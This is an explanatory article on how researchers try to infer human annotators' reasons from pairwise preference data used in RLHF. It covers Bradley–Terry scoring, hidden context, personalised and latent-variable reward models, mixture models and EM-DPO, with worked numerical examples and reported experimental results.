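# Inferring annotators' reasons from pairwise preference data

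## What a pairwise choice records and what counts as a reason

Companies that build chatbots train their language models partly on human judgements of the models' answers. The most common kind of judgement is a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. An annotator is anyone who makes such choices, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user who votes between two answers. These datasets contain many choices but few explanations, so researchers have tried to infer the annotators' reasons from their choices. How far they can succeed depends on what information a comparison contains and on what counts as a reason.

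### Collecting the comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these data valuable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's request. Second, the developer collects human comparisons and uses them to fit a reward model, which scores any response. Third, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in building a chatbot, and in academic work, comparisons made by AI systems do about as well as human ones. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

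Professional workforces produce much of this data. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as running about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and says a small one costs around $500,000. Before work starts, the buyer and vendor agree on long instructions covering priorities and awkward cases. These instructions make it harder to infer an annotator's own reasons, since a worker who follows them is applying somebody else's criteria. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or fall back on their own values. Other projects ask for personal opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to rely solely on their own preferences. The median annotator made 67 comparisons.

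### What the record leaves out

Suppose two annotators, Ruth and Omar, see the prompt "Does rent control help tenants?" and the same two answers. One answer is three sentences long and says that rent control protects people who already have a flat. The other makes the same point and adds four paragraphs on how rent control shrinks the supply of housing. Both choose the short answer. Ruth chooses it because she is reading on her phone and wants to finish quickly. Omar chooses it because he supports rent control and finds the four paragraphs slanted.

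The usual format records each choice as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so Ruth's and Omar's records are identical. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that the missing rationale makes such data hard to audit. Often the annotator's identity is missing too, because developers pool the data anonymously. Even the question annotators were asked can be lost. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give an example in *Distributional Preference Learning*: annotators judged helpfulness in one part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and harmlessness in another, and a developer who merges the two parts loses track of which criterion each choice was based on.

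Pairwise data also tends to lose how strongly an annotator preferred one response to another. Developers often reduce an annotator's ranking of several responses to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, a practice described in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), and don't use the size of the difference. An annotator with no view may still have to pick one. Answers to opinion surveys shift markedly when people can say "I don't know", and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason to suspect that some recorded choices reflect no settled preference.

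Some datasets record more than the annotator's choice. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four judgements of each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The annotators also stated how strong their preference was and which response they found more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, which comes closer to a reason than most records do. They could also call a tie, and did so in about 26% of judgements in the version of the data that *ResponseRank* analyses. *ResponseRank*'s experiments ignored the ties, and they kept one judgement in four for training to imitate ordinary RLHF data.

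### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to about 73% with a gap of 1, about 88% with a gap of 2 and about 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gap affects these probabilities, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

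The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice, and training lowers the average penalty. Suppose the model gives the short answer on rent control a score of 1.4 and the long one 0.4, which means it assigns a 73% probability to the short answer being chosen. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the short answer and 1.31 if they pick the long one, in which case training has to move the scores further.

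Ruth's and Omar's choices each add 0.31 and change the parameters in exactly the same way. Both raise the scores of the short answer and of other answers that resemble it. These two records don't determine whether the resemblance that counts is brevity or the absence of criticism of rent control.

### Four claims about a reason

The claim that Ruth and Omar chose the short answer *because it was short* can mean at least four things, and each usually takes more evidence to establish than the one before it.

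The weakest claim about a response feature is that it predicts the choice. A response feature is any describable difference between two responses, such as length, tone or a refusal to answer. Someone who knew only which answer was shorter, and guessed that annotators like short answers, would have guessed right both times. So would someone who went by any other feature that happened to accompany length. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, in a place where coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones. The cup's colour predicts the choice perfectly but is not part of the person's reason.

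The next claim is that the feature caused the choice, meaning that the person would have chosen differently if the feature had been different and all else the same. If the critical answer were cut to three sentences, Ruth would no longer object to it, but Omar still would. If the friendly answer were padded with a neutral history of rent laws until it was the longer of the two, Ruth would abandon it and Omar would not. Length therefore predicted both choices but caused only Ruth's. A feature can cause a choice without the annotator having considered it. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening words of a response disproportionately influence the choice, and few annotators would defend a choice on that ground.

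Another claim is that the annotator would cite the feature when asked. Ruth would, while Omar might name the four slanted paragraphs or might say that the short answer was clearer, either because he doesn't want to discuss politics with whoever pays him or because he sincerely thinks so. The ladder is not strict here, because people can cite what did not move them and fail to cite what did. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, hypothesize that self-report is most trustworthy about the properties of the options, because people may know fairly well which properties they attended to and much less well what in the situation made them attend to those.

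The most ambitious claim is that the feature expresses a value or belief the annotator holds. Omar thinks rent control keeps people in their homes, and he cares about that. We would expect the same conviction to affect how he votes and which newspaper articles he finds fair. Ruth has no such view about length. Brevity caused her choice and she would give it as her reason, but on another day, at a desk, she might want the four paragraphs. If a dataset listed both of them as people who value concision, it would misstate Omar's motive and overstate Ruth's. Listing both as supporters of rent control would be correct for Omar but would attribute a political view to Ruth that nothing in her choice supports.

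### Reasons as the properties that matter to the chooser

Philosophers have a more exact account of choosing for a reason. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) start by distinguishing normative reasons, which bear on what a person ought to prefer, from motivating reasons, which bear on what the person does prefer. The danger of reckless driving is a normative reason against it, even for a driver who doesn't care about the danger. Researchers who study annotators are trying to find motivating reasons, whether good or bad.

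In Dietrich and List's model, a motivating reason is a proposition that may affect someone's preference for the options it is true of. Only some propositions motivate a person at a given time. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of them, and the person prefers the option whose combination of motivating reasons ranks higher. Dietrich and List give the example of someone choosing between health care that is available to everyone but costly for them and care that is cheap for them but not universal. The person ranks having both universal availability and cheapness first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone, then neither. They prefer the universal care if both considerations motivate them, but the cheap care if only cheapness does, even though the weighing relation is the same. In the reverse case, Ruth and Omar make the same choice although different considerations motivate them.

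The later paper applies the idea to choices in context. A shopper sees a yoghurt as a bundle of properties. Its low fat content may matter to the shopper, but whether its label has an odd number of letters does not. Some properties, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf, depend on the other options. "Shorter" is one of these, because a 150-word answer can be the shorter one in one comparison and the longer one in the next. An annotator who cares about relative length and one who wants answers under 200 words have different reasons, even if they often choose the same answer.

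Schwarz raises two difficulties. First, the model lacks an informative account of what makes a property matter. If a property matters simply because it is one of the person's reasons, the model presupposes the notion of a reason and cannot explain it. Second, when people are asked for a reason, they may cite a fact they need not care about in itself. Someone who carries an umbrella will say that it is raining, but what they care about is staying dry, and the umbrella serves that purpose because of the rain. Omar could likewise explain his choice by saying that the city council votes on rent control next month. The vote is not a property of either answer, and it makes sense as a reason only together with something he wants and something he believes about how slanted answers affect voters. A stated reason may therefore give either the value or the belief and leave the other unsaid.

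### The inversion problem

Research on recommendation algorithms faces the same gap between choice and motive. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) define an inversion problem as one where the goal concerns a mental state that behavioural data do not directly measure, so it has to be inferred from behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry designed to learn its owner's preferences, which restocks whatever gets eaten. The owner has a weakness for crisps and used to keep it in check by buying small bags, but the pantry orders bigger and bigger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very well and reliably restocks milk, but the owner now eats more crisps than they want to and is on balance ambivalent about the pantry.

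Their example from expert work is closer to annotation. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns from what radiologists said about earlier X-rays, but the hospital wants it to predict what a radiologist would conclude after careful reflection. Studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. An algorithm that predicts radiologists' statements well will also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

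The article also describes an audit of Facebook, which found that the site ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after allowing for the user's interest in the content. In a survey, the same users said they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to quick, automatic clicking. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern, and in a laboratory version time pressure appeared to increase the bias. Annotators working through dozens of comparisons in a session may well choose quickly and automatically too, though the audit did not study them.

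More data of the same kind do not solve an inversion problem. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return reveals a distance only to someone who knows how sound travels in water. Interpreting choices similarly requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, which people apply to one another without noticing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes or the liberal arts had something to do with it, not that the student wanted a university earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model, fitted to thousands of features at once, treats all such differences as equally plausible contributors.

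### What people want the reasons for

One purpose is auditing. Clifford and colleagues consider the opacity of preference data especially troubling where developers treat the data as a proxy for human values. An auditor of the rent-control comparisons would want to know whether the finished chatbot will be terse or politically slanted. The auditor only needs to find out which features the reward model has learned to reward. The claim that the annotators wanted a slanted chatbot is the strongest of the four and needs separate evidence.

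Reasons also help to predict choices on new prompts. Dietrich and List observe that a ranking of options a person has already compared has no bearing on options the person has never seen, whereas properties recur in new combinations. They add that an explanation that fits past choices by coincidence is more likely to fail in new settings. Suppose Ruth and Omar compare another pair of answers on rent control, this time with the criticism in the short one. Ruth, still on her phone, chooses the short answer, and Omar chooses the long one. A predictor that attributed both earlier choices to length would get Omar's new choice wrong.

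Personalisation is the third use. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) starts from the point that a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons together yields a chatbot that reflects the preferences of the population. But a detailed answer that suits one user is too wordy for another, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Ruth's case looks easy, since the chatbot could give her shorter answers whenever she is on her phone. Omar's is harder, because his choices suggest a chatbot that spares him the arguments against rent control, and he might, like the owner of the pantry, have mixed feelings about getting one. Wojtowicz and colleagues object that users of ordinary preference models cannot inspect, contest or correct what the model has inferred about them. If the inference were written as a sentence, such as "prefers answers that favour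 rent control", Omar could at least read it and delete it.

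## Hidden context and latent-variable reward models

Ruth was reading on her phone, and Omar supports rent control. These facts influenced their choices but don't appear in the record. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such influences hidden context, which they define as any information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the question they were answering, and passing circumstances such as the day of the week. It also includes momentary mistakes, since these affect choices too.

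In their notation, a response a has a score u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context. An ordinary reward model gives the response a single score regardless of z. To account for z, researchers treat it as a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that they assume influenced the annotators' choices, and estimate it from those choices. Some assume that annotators fall into a few discrete groups. Others place each annotator on continuous scales or describe each one in words.

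### What a pooled reward model ranks first

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model that ignores hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the others. The name comes from a voting rule under which a candidate earns points for each rival that a voter ranks lower. The result holds when the developer draws pairs of responses uniformly at random, collects unlimited comparisons and fits a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

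Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in all of them.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the choices, but B has the highest total win rate because everyone prefers it to C. No three scores can reproduce all these win rates under the Bradley–Terry model, so training finds the scores for which each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones. B's score ends up about 0.3 above A's and 1.5 above C's. The model therefore predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators choose A.

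The resulting ranking is B, A, C, which no annotator holds, so anyone who looked for the annotators' reasons in these scores would be explaining preferences that none of them has. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collected. If the developer had collected only comparisons of A and B, A would have come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% in the example pretended to rank C above B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win. Their choices between B and C would then reflect strategy rather than their real preference.

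Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. The same paper gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour other content, even though the grant matters far more to the poorer students than its mention bothers the others.

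### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method, distributional preference learning, that predicts a range of scores for each response. The range represents how the score varies with the hidden context, so it would not shrink to a point even with unlimited data. One version of the method predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a normal distribution. The other, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In the first version, the chance of choosing A over B is

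P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins about 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it wins only about 64% of the time. Training can therefore account for inconsistent choices by widening the spread of the responses concerned.

The statistic r² is the share of the variation in scores across a whole dataset that comes from differences between responses. The model attributes the rest to hidden context. To test the method, the researchers trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness judgements alone, on its harmlessness judgements alone, and on the two merged, which hides whether each choice was about helpfulness or harmlessness.

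| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the labels lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected that something was missing, but not what it was. An auditor could not tell from an r² of 0.53 that the missing variable was the question put to the annotators; the researchers knew because they had mixed the labels themselves. The categorical version also gives 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, so r² is informative only when compared with that of another model of the same kind. For individual responses, the researchers recommend that developers read those with the widest spreads and work out the cause themselves.

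The spread is useful even when its cause is unknown. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The researchers then ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each categorical spread, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

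But this would not help a developer who wanted to know what Omar thinks. The formula treats the scores of the two answers as independent, so the model can't represent that whoever marks one up also marks the other down.

### Inferring a latent vector from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) estimates the hidden context of each person separately. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a system that works in four steps:

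1. The developer gathers several comparisons made by the same person. VPL needs no other personal information, but it does need records that link each person's choices.
2. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
3. A neural network called the encoder reads the person's comparisons together and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector z, which is a shorter list of numbers. It outputs a distribution because a few choices leave the person's preferences uncertain.
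4. The system draws a z from that distribution and gives it to the reward model together with the embedding of a new response. The resulting score depends on both.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

average log P(choice given z) − β × D

The first term measures how well the model fits the choices. The penalty D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard normal distribution, and β sets its weight. For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). D is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, which is what the encoder would output if it had learned nothing about the person. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, D is about 2.3. The encoder should therefore move a person's distribution away from the standard normal only when this makes their choices easier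 to predict, which discourages it from memorising individuals.

Poddar and colleagues found no large dataset of realistic preferences from diverse users, so they simulated the users in their language experiments. The simplest experiment had two pet owners who agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the middle two. On the comparisons where they disagreed, VPL predicted every choice correctly, while an ordinary reward model predicted 63% correctly. The harder tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user always chose the response with the higher score on one quality, and the researchers dropped the comparisons on which all users agreed. With two users, VPL was 75% accurate and the ordinary model was 50% accurate.

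A further check suggests that the gain came from information about the user. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers given to the encoder, VPL still did better than the ordinary model. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, the two models did equally well.

The gain has proved hard to reproduce. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran VPL on newer language models and found that the encoder often ended up outputting the same distribution for everyone. They call this posterior collapse, a known problem in related models. The reward model already has the full text of the response. If it can fit the choices reasonably well from that, training can reduce the penalty to zero by making z uninformative, which leaves an ordinary reward model with an unused input.

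| Experiment | Ordinary model | VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, two simulated users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, four simulated users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Kim and Kim, two simulated users, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Kim and Kim, four simulated users, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The two sets of tests were probably not identical. If two users disagree on every comparison and are equally common, a model that cannot tell them apart should get 50%, so the 62.6% suggests that the later test included choices that a single ranking could predict. In the later test, though, VPL gained almost nothing. With four users, its latent vector collapsed at every β that Kim and Kim tried. With two users and the β used for the table, about 91% of the latent coordinates varied between inputs, but accuracy only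 matched the ordinary model's, so a latent vector can evidently differ between people without containing useful information about their preferences.

Kim and Kim diagnose collapse by constructing an imaginary opposite for each annotator, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. A working encoder gives the opposite roughly the annotator's mean vector with its signs reversed, while a collapsed encoder gives both the same mean vector. Their method adds a training term that rewards this reversal, and also changes the encoder and the reward model. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, uses the same kind of term and treats collapse as a known limitation of VPL. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a more basic failure in two simulated control tasks, where the encoder began to output invalid numbers and training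 broke down.

### Weighting a shared set of scores

Low-rank reward models need no encoder. They assume that a few scoring functions, shared by everyone, underlie all the annotators' preferences, and that people differ only in how they weight them. With two functions, the score that annotator i gives a response is

score = w_i1 × R_1(response) + w_i2 × R_2(response)

The model learns the functions R from all annotators together and the weights w from each annotator's own choices. For a new annotator, it keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which should take few comparisons. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same weighted sum without that restriction, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic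 Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the weighted sum with the kind of probabilistic inference VPL uses.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on real people as well as simulated ones. In one test, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. LoRe learned its shared functions from 150 comparisons by each of 20 workers, and it correctly predicted 66.5% of choices across all 40, while a single pooled model predicted 63.7%. The gap was larger on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots by 1,500 people in 75 countries, where LoRe scored 71.0% and the pooled model 62.5%.

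*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in the code released with LoRe that invalidates the PRISM result. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its punctuation. LoRe's accuracy was about 98% with the bug and about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues fixed it, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. The LoRe team confirmed to them that the bug had affected the published figures. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the test on Reddit summaries.

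Their own method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, so a researcher can delete the deviations and measure the effect on accuracy. On 200 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, deleting them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 people the model had not seen, personal weights learned from 5 to 50 comparisons never did better than the shared weights. Personal weights showed no reliable benefit on the PRISM dataset either.

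Eldagla and colleagues tested whether this result arose because the method can't detect personal differences at all. In simulated users with conflicting preferences, each user's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. Planting an artificial split in the PRISM data also raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong differences of this form, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the embeddings represent differently.

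*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such models can learn efficiently only if annotators' weights vary in every latent direction that could change which response is best. If everyone in a pool cared about brevity twice as much as about politeness, the model could learn only a combined score from their choices. It could not separate the two considerations, so what it had learned would be of little use for a newcomer with other priorities.

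### Latent descriptions written in words

The latent description can also be text. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a short persona for each user. The model first reads some of the user's past comparisons without being told the outcome, guesses which response the user chose and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It does this ten times with different subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user. The model then writes the persona from these explanations. The system searches in a similar way for the past comparisons most useful as examples. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to compare responses, receives the persona and the examples and predicts the user's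 next choice.

The researchers tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, and on 723 participants in PRISM. They kept only comparisons on which several LLM judges disagreed, so all the accuracies are low. The table gives results for two sizes of the Llama model. The last row shows results for an ordinary reward model fitted to everyone's choices, with no information about the individual.

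| What the judge receives | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| *Pooled reward model* | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

SynthesizeMe improved the judge, but with the larger model the gain came from the examples of users' raw choices, not the persona. The persona alone lowered accuracy slightly, and adding it to the examples made no difference on Arena. The smaller model did gain from personas on Arena, and when it wrote them with instructions refined on the larger model, the full method reached 61.6%. The margins of error there are about four points either way. The pooled reward model did better than every personalised judge, though it had the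 advantage of training on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources. It also did better than VPL, which Ryan and colleagues ran on the same users.

The researchers checked the personas against the sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. A language model rated 56% of the 70B model's personas as strong matches for their users' statements. When the researchers paired personas with random users, it still rated 46–47% as strong matches. Much of the personas' content is evidently general enough to fit almost anyone, and a persona that reads convincingly may still be false.

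### What a latent coordinate means

Suppose a low-rank model has learned two scoring functions from Ruth, Omar and many others, and these happen to measure brevity and support for rent control. Ruth's weights are (2, 0) and Omar's are (0, 2). In their first comparison, the short answer was also more favourable to rent control, so its scores minus the long answer's are (1, 1). In their second comparison, the short answer contained the criticism, so the difference is (1, −1). Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives Ruth a gap of 2 in favour of the short answer both times. Omar's gap is 2 the first time and −2 the second, so he switches to the long answer.

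Now rotate both axes by 45 degrees and write the same weights and differences in the new coordinates.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's weights | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Omar's weights | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| First comparison, short minus long | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Second comparison, short minus long | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Ruth's score gaps | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
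| Omar's score gaps | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

Rotating the axes doesn't change any prediction. On the original axes, Ruth and Omar have nothing in common, while on the rotated axes they share one trait and are opposites on another. No comparison could show which description is right, because both give every possible pair of responses the same score gap.

If V is the matrix of scoring functions and w is a person's weights, the scores depend only on the product Vw. For any invertible matrix M, such as a rotation, replacing V with VM and w with M⁻¹w leaves the product unchanged, since (VM)(M⁻¹w) = Vw. Eldagla and colleagues prove this for their own model and note that a suitable M can make a single scoring function resemble a named concept to any degree. They therefore interpret only the product, which is the person's overall scoring of responses.

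LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which excludes most such changes, including the rotation above. But this rule is a modelling convenience, and there is no particular reason to think that axes satisfying it match what annotators care about. In VPL, a developer could likewise rotate every latent vector and adjust the reward model's first layer to undo the rotation, without changing any score.

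A coordinate therefore needs a name from outside the model before it can count as a reason. Poddar and colleagues could show that their latent vectors formed separate clusters for users who valued helpfulness and users who valued honesty, because they had created those users and could label the points. Real annotators have no such labels. One substitute is to have a language model write pairs of responses that differ in a single named quality and see which latent direction separates them. When Eldagla and colleagues did this with two language models given the same instructions, the directions for "creativity" nearly coincided, but those for "repetition" were partly opposed. A persona avoids the rotation problem because its words already have meanings, but those words are a language model's guess. A researcher would still have to test whether brevity caused Ruth's choice, or ask her.

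## Annotator types: mixture models and clustering

VPL and low-rank models give every annotator their own position in a continuous space. Many researchers instead assume that annotators fall into a few types, and that everyone of the same type scores responses the same way. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents this as a compromise between one reward model for everybody, which fits people poorly, and one per person, which is impractical. Types also appeal to anyone looking for annotators' reasons, because groups are easy to name and a name like "people who want short answers" sounds like an explanation.

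### Several scorings at once

A mixture model assumes K types. Type k has its own scoring function r_k and makes up a share η_k of the annotators, and the shares add up to 1. If σ stands for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a randomly picked annotator chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = η_1 σ(r_1(A) − r_1(B)) + … + η_K σ(r_K(A) − r_K(B))

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a mixture. Suppose half the annotators score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, while the other half score all three equally and so choose at random. A then beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Score gaps add up in a Bradley–Terry model, so a single model that matched these rates would have A beating C 83% of the time, but in the mixture A beats C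 only 74% of the time. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that a single model always has some error, however flexible its scoring function, and that their lower bound on this error rises as the types disagree more.

A single reward model trained on all annotators' choices is less accurate for minorities. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences and trained one reward model on both groups' choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

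### How EM-DPO finds the types

A developer who doesn't know the annotators' types can use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure, to estimate them while training one model per type. EM starts from a rough guess, then alternates between using the models to estimate each annotator's type from their choices and using those estimates to improve the models.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become under the trained model than under the original one, multiplied by a constant. The combined method, EM-DPO, works as follows:

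1. The developer makes K copies of a language model and gives each type an equal share. Identical copies would predict every choice equally well and never separate, so the researchers begin with a rough grouping from k-means, a simple algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and then moves the centres.
2. In the E-step, the developer calculates each annotator's probability of belonging to each type. For type k, this means multiplying the type's share by the probability its model gives to each of the annotator's choices, then dividing by the sum of the same products for all types.
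3. In the M-step, each type's new share is the average of these probabilities across annotators. The developer also retrains each type's model on everyone's comparisons, weighted by the annotators' probabilities of belonging to that type.
4. The developer repeats the E-step and the M-step. The experiments used five rounds.

For example, a mixture might have two types with equal shares, and a person might have made three choices. Type 1's model gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and type 2's model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the person belongs to type 1 with probability 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.060), or about 0.85. In the M-step, each of the three comparisons has a weight of 0.85 in training type 1's model and 0.15 in training type 2's. Three more choices with the same probabilities would raise the 0.85 to 0.97. The result also depends on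 the shares. If type 1 made up only 10% of annotators, the original three choices would give the person a 38% chance of belonging to it.

The calculation assumes that an annotator's type is independent of which prompts they see. This holds if the developer assigns prompts at random. It is doubtful if annotators write their own prompts, because someone who keeps asking about rent control gives evidence of their type before choosing between any responses.

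### The experiments

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators. The first dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains poll results from many countries. The researchers simulated people from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, with answers drawn according to the probabilities in their country's poll. A second option, drawn at random, served as the rejected answer. The researchers ran EM-DPO with four types. The table shows how often the best model in each set predicted the choices of people from each country.

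| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| k-means, then one model per cluster | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO gained about three points in Britain, the smallest group, but did slightly worse than the single model in Indonesia and Mexico. The comparison also favours EM-DPO a little, because the researchers picked the best of its four models for each country after the fact but had only two k-means models to pick from. EM-DPO looks better on the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, where it beat even the models trained on known countries. The researchers take this as a sign that EM-DPO found structure within countries. But a wider gap can also mean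 that the models make the same predictions with more confidence, and accuracy didn't rise with the gap.

The second dataset, MPI, contains 990 phrases, each related to a personality trait. The researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated person chose once between two phrases. EM-DPO predicted the opposites' choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, close to chance, as the theory predicts for one binary choice per person. When each person instead chose the best of three phrases, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both. Models trained on known personalities reached 76% and 77%.

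### Hard assignment and clustering by behaviour

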